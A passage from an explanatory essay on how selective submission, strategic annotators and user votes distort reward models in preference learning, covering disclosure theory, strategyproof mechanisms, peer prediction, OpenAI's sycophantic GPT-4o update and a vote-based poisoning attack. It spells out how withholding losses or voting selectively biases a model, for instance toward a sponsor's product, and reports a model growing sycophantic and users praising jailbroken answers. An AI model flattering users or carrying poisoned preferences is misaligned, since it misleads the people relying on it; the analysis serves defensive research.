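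Taken alone, a pass on this test would raise the receiver's belief from 1/2 to 5/6. But she knows about the repetition, and after allowing for the number of attempts the sender may have had, she puts a bad product's chance of passing at least once at 1/3. Her belief is therefore exactly 3/4. She adopts, and the overall adoption rate is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or two-thirds. Each test is stricter than the one a committed sender would use, but selective disclosure offsets the extra strictness.

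The same arithmetic applies to the designer who was choosing among 90 candidate behaviours, 18 of them wanted, with an adoption threshold of 0.6. An interested party with the same random number of private tests would use a test that passes every wanted behaviour and one in eleven of the unwanted ones. The party would again get 30 behaviours adopted, 12 of them unwanted. Taken at face value, a single pass would imply a 0.73 probability that users want the behaviour.

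A designer who takes passes at face value does worse. The party can then use a more lenient test, which passes one unwanted behaviour in six, and repeat it until something passes or its tests run out. On average, about 21 unwanted behaviours get through along with the 18 wanted ones. If she gains 2 points for each wanted behaviour and loses 3 for each unwanted one, as before, she ends up about 26 points worse off than if she had adopted nothing.

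A disclosed test result can support the opposite of what it appears to support. In another of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the sender has three experiments. He uses one to learn the true state, never discloses its result, and runs the same noisy test with the other two. One outcome of that test has a probability of about 0.42 in state 1 and 0.58 in state 0, so it appears to favour state 0. But in state 1 he shows this outcome if either test produces it, which happens two-thirds of the time, and in state 0 he shows it only if both tests produce it, which happens one-third of the time. A receiver who understands his strategy concludes that state 1 is twice as likely as state 0. A learner that treated the record as an ordinary test result would conclude that state 0 is more likely.

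The theorem describes only the best equilibrium for the sender, and other equilibria may be worse for him. It also relies on the receiver reacting badly to any unexpected disclosure, such as a pass on an unfamiliar test. Arieli and Stewart mention independent work by Yifan Dai, Drew Fudenberg and Harry Pei, who use a stronger notion of equilibrium and a model in which the sender also commits to a public experiment. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei identify conditions under which the sender cannot reach the full-commitment payoff.

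The result is also sensitive to the possibility that the sender has no experiment at all. For senders whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, Arieli and Stewart work out exactly how common this can be before the equilibrium fails. Silence must lead to the action the sender likes least among those he would induce with commitment. The belief behind that action must be a mixture of the prior, from senders with no evidence, and the beliefs of senders who are hiding something. If the prior is 0.5 and the belief behind the worst action is 0.2, senders with no evidence can account for up to 40% of the cases in which that action occurs. If that belief is 0, they can't account for any.

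In the product example it is 0, so any chance of having no experiment leaves the sender worse off. If one sender in ten has none, the highest achievable adoption rate falls from two-thirds to 60%. Requiring every supplier to submit at least one test therefore doesn't necessarily protect the receiver, because it restores the condition under which selective disclosure works as well for the sender as commitment.

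### The best of a known number

A receiver who knows how many observations a sender had to choose from can sometimes learn more from an observation the sender selected than from a random one. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few observations. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she infers that the rest are no better than the worst of these. If he has ten user ratings and shows her a 9 and two 8s, she knows that none of the other seven is above 8.

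In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study when this kind of selection helps or hurts the receiver. They compare a random observation with the highest of k observations, where each observation is the true state plus an independent error. Selection raises the reported value, but a receiver who knows k can subtract the average increase. Whether selection helps her then depends on whether the errors of selected observations are more or less spread out than those of random ones.

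When errors are normally distributed, selected observations are less spread out than random ones. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten observations is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only about 0.59. A receiver who subtracts 1.54 therefore has a better measurement than one random observation would give her. With exponentially distributed errors, where large positive errors are more common, the standard deviation of the best of ten rises to about 1.24, and she is worse off. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between these cases. In its standard form, selecting the best of k observations shifts the distribution up by ln k and leaves the spread unchanged.

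Di Tillio and colleagues apply this to examinations in which candidates choose which questions to answer, and to clinical trials in which a researcher steers healthier patients towards a new treatment. They also find cases where the receiver should limit how much the sender may show. If the sender can gather observations easily but presenting each one takes a lot of effort, and the errors are of a helpful kind, a limit gives the sender a reason to search through many observations and present the best.

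With normal errors, the receiver benefits from seeing the highest of k observations but is worse off if she sees only observations above a fixed cutoff. The cutoff removes low values whatever the state is, and she needs low values to recognise a low state.

These comparisons all assume that the receiver knows how the sender selected the evidence. In an earlier draft, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) call this "anticipated" selection and treat unanticipated selection as an extension. A receiver who mistakes the best of ten observations for a random one overestimates the state by 1.54, however much the smaller spread might have helped her.

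### What selective submission does to a reward model

The standard likelihood for training a reward model does not account for whether a record was kept, so a missing record does not count as evidence. The effect of selection on what the model learns can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Take two responses to a prompt, A and B, and let p be the probability that an evaluator prefers A. A supplier who wants A to score well submits every record in which A won, and each record in which A lost with probability q. Out of n comparisons, the developer receives about np wins and n(1 − p)q losses. The observed win rate, s, is

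s = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Dividing the wins by the losses gives the observed odds:

s / (1 − s) = (p / (1 − p)) × (1/q)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the natural logarithm of these odds. Therefore

fitted gap = true gap + ln(1/q)

The error does not depend on the number of comparisons, n. More data from the same supplier narrows the statistical uncertainty around the wrong value, so the developer becomes more confident in it.

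Suppose 40% of evaluators prefer A to B, and the supplier submits all of A's wins but only a quarter of its losses. In 1,000 comparisons, A wins 400 and loses 600. The developer receives the 400 wins and about 150 of the losses, so A's observed win rate is 400/550, or about 0.73. Withholding the other losses adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the true reward gap of −0.41, which makes the fitted gap 0.98. The reward model therefore scores A above B, even though most evaluators prefer B and every label in the dataset is true.

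The table shows the same pair at other values of q. The last column gives the factor by which optimisation multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B, with the penalty coefficient β at 0.5.

| Share of losses submitted (q) | Records received per 1,000 | Observed win rate for A | Fitted gap | Change in the policy's odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | −0.41 | × 0.44 |
| 2/3 | 800 | 50% | 0 | × 1 |
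| 1/2 | 700 | 57% | 0.29 | × 1.8 |
| 1/4 | 550 | 73% | 0.98 | × 7.1 |
| 1/10 | 460 | 87% | 1.90 | × 44 |

The learned preference reverses as soon as q falls below p/(1 − p). The closer people are to evenly split, the smaller the share of losses the supplier has to drop. When 45% of people prefer A, dropping a fifth of the losses is enough. When 40% do, the supplier has to drop just over a third, and when only 10% do, about eight in nine.

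Selection multiplies the policy's odds by (1/q)^(1/β). When β is 0.5 and q is 1/4, this factor is 16, and it grows as the developer optimises harder by lowering β. Direct preference optimisation produces the same distortion in its idealised solution.

A supplier who drops wins and losses at the same rate does no harm apart from shrinking the dataset. If he submits wins with probability w and losses with probability l, the gap shifts by ln(w/l), which is zero when w = l. The same formula applies when nobody intends to distort the data. If people who prefer A are twice as likely to submit their judgement as people who prefer B, the gap rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

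This gives the supplier much more influence than the prosecutor had, because Bayes plausibility does not constrain the beliefs of a learner that doesn't know about the selection. The supplier can raise the score of every response he favours at once, and he gains even if the developer reacts linearly to the score.

#### Why the fit gives no warning

Selected data can fit the Bradley-Terry formula well enough to raise no alarm. Suppose the true preferences follow the formula, and the supplier favours every response with a certain trait, such as a mention of a sponsor's product. When a response with the trait loses to one without it, he submits the comparison only with probability q. He submits all other comparisons.

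Every gap between a response with the trait and one without it then rises by ln(1/q), and all other gaps stay the same. A reward function that adds ln(1/q) to the reward of each response with the trait reproduces these gaps exactly. The selected records are therefore indistinguishable from an honest sample from people who like the trait more. Testing the model on held-out records from the same supplier won't reveal the selection, because the model predicts those records correctly.

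A careless supplier can leave traces in the data. For example, if he drops A's losses to B but not its losses to C, the reward gap estimated from direct comparisons of A and B will no longer match the gap implied by comparing each with C. A developer with enough comparisons of all three pairs could notice the mismatch, though real preferences that don't fit a single reward score can also cause one.

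Submitting only a quarter of A's losses raises the fitted gap by ln 4. This exactly parallels the Gumbel case in Di Tillio and colleagues' work. If A could draw four of the Gumbel errors that underlie the Bradley-Terry formula and keep the highest, its perceived reward would also rise by ln 4. Learners can subtract the increase if they know the number of draws or the share of losses submitted, but will otherwise mistake it for quality.

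#### Recovering the true preference

The developer observes s but wants p. Rearranging the formula for the odds gives

p = qs / (qs + 1 − s)

If q is unknown, the observed win rate doesn't determine the true rate, p. An observed rate of 0.73 is consistent with a p of 0.73 and no selection, a p of 0.4 and a q of 1/4, or a p of 0.21 and a q of 1/10. For the same observed rate, p approaches zero as q does. These combinations all give the observed records the same probability, so no statistical method can distinguish between them using the records alone. A prior belief about q would favour some combinations, but more records from the same source would never correct that belief if it was wrong. Partial knowledge of q narrows the range of possible values for p.

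A developer who knows q can correct for the selection by subtracting ln(1/q) from the fitted gap, or by giving each recorded loss a weight of 1/q when fitting the model. In the example, the 150 recorded losses then count as 600, and the estimated win rate returns to 40%. The corrected estimate is less precise because it uses fewer records. The standard error of the gap is about 0.096, compared with 0.065 for the full dataset.

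If the developer gets q wrong, the estimated preference will be wrong too. A developer who believes the supplier submitted half the losses, when he submitted a quarter, will estimate that 57% of people prefer A. This corrects half of the shift, but the estimate still shows a majority for A when most people prefer B.

The developer can use a count of the judged pairs instead of q. If the developer knows that evaluators judged 1,000 pairs and that the supplier submits every win for A, then all 450 missing records must be losses, and the true win rate is 400 out of 1,000. This is the unravelling argument applied to a dataset. Like Milgrom's buyer, the developer must be able to verify how much evidence existed and know which outcome the supplier favours.

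Counting every missing record as a loss fails for the same reason that unravelling fails in Dye's setting. Suppose an honest supplier's annotators skip 40% of the pairs because they run out of time. Out of 1,000 pairs, 600 come back, with 240 wins for A and 360 losses, and A's observed win rate of 40% is correct. A developer who counts the missing records as losses would put A's support at 24%. To treat this supplier fairly without trusting a dishonest one, she needs to know why the records are missing.

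## Annotators who misreport, and rules that reward honest reports

Suppose five annotators each have an ideal level of detail for a model's answers, and on a scale from 0 to 10 their ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the mean of their reports, honest reports give 5. The annotator who wants 8 can report 10 instead, which moves the mean to 5.4. The annotator who wants 2 has the same reason to report 0. If both exaggerate, the mean goes back to 5, but two of the five reports are now false.

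The median stays at 5 if the annotator who wants 8 reports 10 instead. That annotator can move the median only by reporting a value below 5, which pushes it further from 8. A rule is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when there is a single scale and people like a result less the further it is from their ideal. Preference learning is harder because responses differ in many ways at once and annotators give comparisons instead of numbers.

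### How a false label pays

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that reward learning often amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, even when its designers never meant to choose one. Under this rule, a response earns a point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. Bradley-Terry fitting gives the same ranking if annotators compare every pair equally often, because it then orders responses by their number of wins.

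Suppose five annotators compare four responses, and a response earns a point each time an annotator prefers it to another. Three annotators rank the responses B, A, C, D and two rank them A, B, C, D, so B wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer A labels B as worse than C and D, B drops to 11 points and A wins. That annotator reported the preference between A and B truthfully and lied only about pairs on which all five agreed.

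Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of behaviour formally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each annotator wants the final policy to suit their own taste, whereas other researchers assume an adversary who corrupts a share of the labels. Each of k annotators receives a fixed set of n comparisons. An annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, and only the annotator knows the weights. Honest annotators label according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their true weights. A strategic annotator picks false weights and labels as an honest person with those weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across annotators.

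One of their examples has two annotators and two features, which could be brevity and warmth. Annotator 1 cares only about brevity and annotator 2 only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest reports, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. Annotator 1 gains 0.25 and annotator 2 loses 0.5.

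Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all the achievable welfare under an existing method that estimates each annotator's reward and maximises the sum. In their construction, ten annotators put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product. Response A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Response B scores 0.01 on product mentions and 1 on decorative formatting, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 9.9 to 0.01. If the eleventh annotator instead claims a weight of 10 on formatting and 0 on everything else, B wins by 10 to 9.9. The eleventh annotator gains 0.01 from the lie, and each of the others loses 0.99.

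The attack works only if the method accepts a report ten times as strong as anyone else's. In comparison data, annotators express a strong preference by choosing consistently, so the eleventh annotator picks the more decorated response every time. A developer could rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size, and B would then lose by 9.9 to about 1. But rescaling would not stop annotator 1 in the earlier example, whose false report would still make B win by 0.53 to 0.50.

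### Why no rule is both honest and good in every case

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voting rule with no element of chance and at least three possible outcomes is strategyproof only if the same voter always gets their way.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theorem by turning any election into a preference-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so annotators' weights can express any ranking. An annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof learning method would give a strategyproof voting rule for these elections, so the theorem implies that the method must either follow one annotator or only ever choose from at most two of the responses.

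Suppose the method follows annotator 1, whose first choice is everyone else's last and whose second choice is everyone else's first. The developer gets a total welfare of 1 but could have had almost k. If the method instead only ever chooses between two responses, in some cases every annotator finds both nearly worthless.

Random choice doesn't help, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof random rule can only mix rules of these two types. If each of k annotators has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, a randomly chosen favourite gives a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost k. In the worst case, then, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 10% with ten annotators. More data cannot raise this limit, since the argument already assumes that the developer knows exactly what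 each annotator reported. The limit describes extreme disagreement, though, and when annotators mostly agree, following one of them loses little welfare.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the impossibility result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Formally, the average feature values that policies can achieve must fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

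1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, large enough to contain the reported weights with high probability.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature separately. Collect all the medians that such picks can produce.
4. Score every policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
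5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The last two steps are the pessimistic part, and they stop the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

To see why the median discourages lying, suppose the developer knew the reported weights exactly. In a box, the best policy raises each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and lowers it to its minimum if the weight is negative. With an odd number of annotators, this is a majority vote on each feature. Someone who likes warmth can only vote for more of it, and exaggerating adds nothing. The method is exactly strategyproof in this case. With real comparisons, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, and this leaves some room for manipulation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

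gain from misreporting ≤ c × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where c is a constant and κ measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the features that policies can vary. If there is one feature and the two responses in each comparison differ by only 0.1 instead of 1, κ is ten times as large, and the annotator has to label 100 times as many comparisons to restore the bound. Guarantees in this field usually require good coverage only of the best policy. This one requires coverage of every policy, because a lie could lead the developer to any of them.

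The second bound concerns the welfare that the developer loses compared with the best policy:

loss ≤ c × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for whichever annotator has the worst coverage. The second term is estimation error, which grows with the number of annotators. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must supply four times as many labels to keep this error constant.

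The first term comes from using a median where welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it for weights drawn independently from any distribution with thin tails, but their derivation also requires the population's median and mean to be equal. If 60% of people put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of +4, the mean is +1 and the median is −1. The method then minimises a feature it should maximise, however many annotators there are.

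The box assumption is also hard to satisfy, because real features often conflict, as brevity and thoroughness do. Suppose the developer can offer only the earlier responses A and B, and three annotators' weights on brevity and warmth are (10, 4), (5, 10) and (7, 2). Under the median weights of 7 and 4, A beats B by 5.5 to 5.25. The first annotator prefers B, which scores 7.5 to A's 7 under their own weights. If they claim a warmth weight of 0, the median for warmth falls to 2 and B wins.

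The method also requires the developer to know who supplied each label and to collect enough labels from each person to estimate all d weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave for future work rewards that are not linear in known features.

### Charging for influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a standard way in economics to give people an incentive to report honestly without such restrictions. It charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others. In the first example with brevity and warmth, annotator 1 pays nothing for an honest report, because annotator 2 alone would also have chosen A. If annotator 1 lied to get B, they would gain 0.25 but pay 0.5. Annotator 2 pays 0.25 even for an honest report, because without annotator 2 the developer would have chosen B, which annotator 1 prefers.

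*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to a provider that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a complete reward model and its number of members. The provider maximises the groups' total reward, minus the usual penalty for drift. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every response, but not equal value, can always gain by understating the value of the one it likes least. With the payments, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and this remains approximately true if the reports contain small errors.

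The groups in this model care about the resulting language model and about money, and value each extra unit of money equally. They must also state their rewards in units of money. Ordinary comparisons don't supply this information, because a Bradley-Terry reward measures how consistently someone picks a response, not how much they would pay for it. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) presents a mechanism in which annotators report probabilities instead of choices, and reporting them truthfully is the best response.

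Rules that reward honest reports can also be hard to compute. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject the VCG mechanism for advertisers who pay to influence a model's replies. VCG requires finding the exact optimum over all possible language models, which nobody can compute. Their own mechanism draws a reply from a limited number of generated candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

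### Paying annotators by comparing their answers

Many annotators work for pay and don't care what the model learns, so they may label carelessly if nobody can check their work. Peer prediction deals with this by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Simply paying for agreement can reward misreporting. Someone who thinks a piece of work is weak, but expects almost everyone else to accept it, earns more by accepting it too.

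Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use a bonus and a penalty to solve this for comparisons. Suppose an annotator who is asked to compare A with B prefers A. The developer asks a second annotator to compare C with B and a third to compare C with A. The first annotator gets a bonus if they and the second both pick the first-named response or both pick the second-named one, and pays an equal penalty if they match the third in the same way. Liking A more than B is a sign that A is good and B is bad, so the annotator should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. If those chances are 60% and 40%, an honest answer earns 0.2 of a bonus on average and a false one loses 0.2. If everybody always picks the first-named response, the bonus and penalty cancel, so nobody earns anything.

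The scheme needs three comparisons that form a triangle, so the developer may have to collect up to six times as many as it otherwise would. It also assumes that annotators are alike. Chen and colleagues tested it on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and chose women of similar age and regional background to avoid large differences in taste. Over 75% of these women would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. On polarised topics, an annotator whose pay depends on two people with opposite tastes may earn more by lying.

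Most importantly for strategic manipulation, Chen and colleagues assume that annotators have no outside reason to distort the ranking. In the example above, a lie costs the annotator 0.4 of a bonus. An annotator who values the false label more than that will still lie, so the developer would need to know how much the false label is worth to the annotator before setting the bonus.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to annotators who rank several responses. An annotator earns a point for each pair of responses they order the same way as a peer and loses one for each pair they order differently. Under the paper's assumptions, honesty raises both the average score and the chance of reaching any given score, which matters to a worker who needs a minimum score to be rehired. Annotators could still agree in advance on a fixed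 ranking, so the developer has to shuffle and rephrase the responses for each person. The guarantee also fails if annotators can coordinate on a low-effort signal, for example by ranking peer reviews by the authors' institutions instead of by quality.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks annotators for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards predictions for being accurate and answers for being more common than predicted. If 30% of annotators prefer a curt reply and the typical prediction was 20%, those who chose it score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. A minority opinion can therefore score well. The drawbacks are that annotators must answer a second, harder question for every label, and that the method relies on them reasoning from a shared prior.

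In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) caution against choosing among these mechanisms by their incentive guarantees alone, because stronger guarantees often depend on stronger assumptions. They also want payments to reflect the quality of each person's work.

All these rules depend on annotators having a preference to report. A payment can make people report what they think, but it can't give them a stable opinion about a response they have barely considered. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) presents evidence from two datasets that many annotators have no preference to report. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

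### Giving more weight to accurate annotators

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies workers who want influence over a platform's decisions, or the pay that comes with that influence. In each round the platform picks prompts with factual answers, such as whether a certain road is congested, and shows the workers two responses to each. The workers report how likely the first response is to be right, and the platform trains its model on the weighted average of their reports. Later the platform learns the truth from sources such as road sensors and adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy.

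Such a rule can make honesty worthwhile if exaggeration lowers a worker's expected accuracy score. Squared error is one measure with this property. A worker who believes the first response has a 70% chance of being right expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism keeps workers truthful and that the platform's total regret, its loss compared with relying on the most accurate worker, grows only as √T over T rounds. The √T result also holds when the platform hears from only one worker per round. Regret grows in proportion to T under the median, which never gives the best worker full credit even if everyone is honest. A common method that estimates workers' reliability from their reports alone has the same problem.

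The mechanism works only if the platform eventually learns the right answer, which it cannot do for questions of taste. It also assumes that workers value influence for its own sake. A worker with a political aim might answer accurately for months to build up weight and then use it on the few prompts they care about, much as Lin and Chen's sender exploits a receiver's trust in past messages.

### Voting on each choice

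In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask how a developer could combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that each person's reward is linear in known features and that people care about how the model behaves.

They summarise a model by its impact, which is an average over the pairs of responses it will choose between in use. For each pair, they subtract one half from the model's probability of picking the first response, then multiply the result by the first response's features minus the second's. To get a person's welfare relative to a model that chooses at random, they multiply the impact on each feature by the person's weight on that feature and add up the products. The set of achievable impacts is convex, which makes the problem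 much easier to analyse in terms of impacts than in terms of model parameters.

A mechanism is strategyproof if and only if it in effect gives each participant their favourite impact from a menu that may depend on other people's reports but not on their own. One family of such mechanisms counts votes on each choice separately and uses only which response each person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating doesn't help. This family includes random dictatorship, which answers each query as a randomly chosen participant would. A single model can reproduce random dictatorship's average effect on everyone's welfare, at least to any desired accuracy.

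Random dictatorship again disadvantages people with strong preferences. Suppose nine people slightly prefer A, by 1 point each, and one person prefers B by 100. A random dictatorship picks A 90% of the time, which is worse for the group than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do compared with the best policy. In four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, it lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare because such extreme patterns did not occur.

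They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, becomes strategyproof when annotators choose their preferred response almost without error and the choices in training match those the model faces in use. The result differs from the Borda example, where a false label about B and C helped A, because the developer uses the rewards differently. In the analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model picks each response with the fitted probability, so an annotator who lies about B and C makes the model choose between them in a way the annotator likes less. In the Borda example, the developer uses only the top-scoring response, so the lie does not have that drawback. Optimising hard against a reward model brings a developer closer to the Borda case.

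### Who chooses the questions

A vendor can move the median by leaving out some annotators, even if every report is honest. In the opening example, if the vendor leaves out the annotators who want 2 and 4, the remaining values are 5, 6 and 8, and the median rises from 5 to 6.

The guarantee that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove does not cover annotators who choose their own examples, because their model fixes the examples and lets only the labels vary. They note that annotators cannot influence their own coverage, κ, which depends on the examples and not the labels. An annotator who picks the examples can influence it. If someone labels a thousand pairs that differ only in length, their data contain no information about their other preferences, and the bound on what they could gain by lying becomes useless. The bound on lost welfare uses the annotator with the worst coverage, so one such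 person can make it useless for the whole group.

An annotator who skips some assigned comparisons may be less of a threat. One step of the proof compares an annotator's true weights with any confidence region the developer might assign to them. Under the box assumption, a lone annotator should therefore gain no more by skipping than the bound already allows for lying, though Kleine Buening and colleagues do not state this result. The result does not protect against a vendor or filter that removes records from many annotators at once.

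VCG payments come closest to covering selection. The charge depends on how a group's reported reward model changes the outcome for others, so it doesn't matter whether the group distorted that model by giving false labels or by leaving out true ones. But Sun and colleagues analyse each prompt separately and take the prompts as given, so a group pays nothing for changing which prompts the provider trains on.

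The developer assigns the pairs in both peer-prediction schemes for comparisons. The scheme for rankings requires the assignment to be independent of what annotators know about the responses, and it scores a pair only if a peer ranks it too. If annotators could choose their own pairs, someone with an agenda could label pairs that nobody else sees and lie about them without losing pay. Hao and Duan also have the platform choose the prompts and responses.

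Wojtowicz and colleagues' result implies that, in pooled RLHF, each annotator influences a choice in proportion to their share of the labels on it. Annotators who pick their own questions can raise that share on the choices they care about most, and can break the required match between training and use. A developer who trains on chatbot users' votes has no assigned set of questions to rely on.

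## Users who shape what their feedback teaches

Chatbot users hold three of the five control points: prompts, labels and submission. Most research on whether people deliberately use this kind of control is about recommendation systems, which pick songs, videos or products based on a person's past behaviour.

### Listeners who train their recommender

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether listeners act with future recommendations in mind, using a music player the researchers built themselves. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what participants did, and only the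 instructions differed.

Before the first session, the researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no information about the algorithm.

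Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

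Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But this would not explain why the listening-time group used fewer likes than the group with no information, since the listening-time group's instructions never mentioned likes. However, if people strategically changed their use of likes to get better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, and suggest that participants may have relied on habits from services like Spotify.

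In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described acting strategically on the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied so much that the 47% is only a rough figure. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked because they didn't want too many similar ones.

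Behaviour like this can mislead the next algorithm that learns from it. Suppose a listener enjoys pop and jazz equally and wants an even mix, but the current algorithm gives a like for a pop song four times the weight of a like for a jazz song. She gives a like to every jazz song she enjoys but to only one in four of the pop songs, and gets the mix she wants. The platform then trains a new algorithm that gives all likes the same weight. Her record has four likes for jazz for every one for pop, so the new algorithm fills 80% of her playlist with jazz. She meant every like she gave, but withholding three-quarters of her likes for pop shifted the odds towards jazz by a factor of four, as much as a supplier shifts them by withholding three-quarters of a response's losses.

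Trials of new algorithms have the same weakness. Cen and colleagues point out that users may click more under a new algorithm because they like its suggestions better or because they are working harder to change them.

The stakes in the experiment were low, and the researchers told participants how the algorithm worked, which real platforms rarely do. Chatbot users also have less to gain from a strategic vote, because it may go into a model that millions of people share, while a listener's like changes their own playlist. Users who care a lot about the answers other people get have the most reason to vote strategically on a shared model.

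### Votes in training and in testing

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, describes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of the signals the company uses to teach models its principles for their behaviour. It adds that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

In a longer account three days later, OpenAI said users' reactions had also influenced its decision to release the update. Before a release, the company gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their votes, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the model. The users who tried this update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the other evaluations generally looked good, and none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because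 of the positive user reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

User votes therefore helped both train and test the model. If votes favour agreeable answers, a model that learns from them will become more agreeable and do well in a trial that counts votes. The trial can't reveal the problem because it has the same bias as the training data. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests any users were trying to make the model sycophantic.

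Some users have aims that a developer would not want to train on. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and complaints in two collections of real chatbot conversations. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests. In one collection, many of the praised answers came from attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users gave praise to encourage it to continue.

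These users wanted to influence the conversation they were in, but a developer who trains on praise would pass their influence on to the next model. Praise was not always a bad sign, though. In the other collection, where people mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality.

### Selective approval of a model's own answers

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what a single user could deliberately teach a model. The attacker has no special access and can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. Most earlier work on data poisoning (corrupting training data to change what a model learns) assumed that the attacker could also write the answers.

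The attack relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The attacker looks for prompts that sometimes produce the answer they want and sometimes an ordinary one, then votes for the wanted answer and against the ordinary one. Training on these votes makes the wanted answer more likely. The attack works best when the two answers are about equally common. If the wanted answer never appears, the attacker has nothing to vote for, and if it always appears, the model has little left to learn.

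The attack matters only if the model also gives the attacker's preferred answer when other people ask ordinary questions. Hillel and colleagues tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained on 2,000 examples, 200 from simulated attacker logs and the rest from a public preference dataset. Their main training method, KTO, uses individual votes for or against an answer. For comparison, they also tested an attacker who could put examples directly into the training data.

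The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer after training.

| What the attacker taught | Attacker's access | Questions with two options | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Privileged | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about an invented animal | Prompts and votes | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
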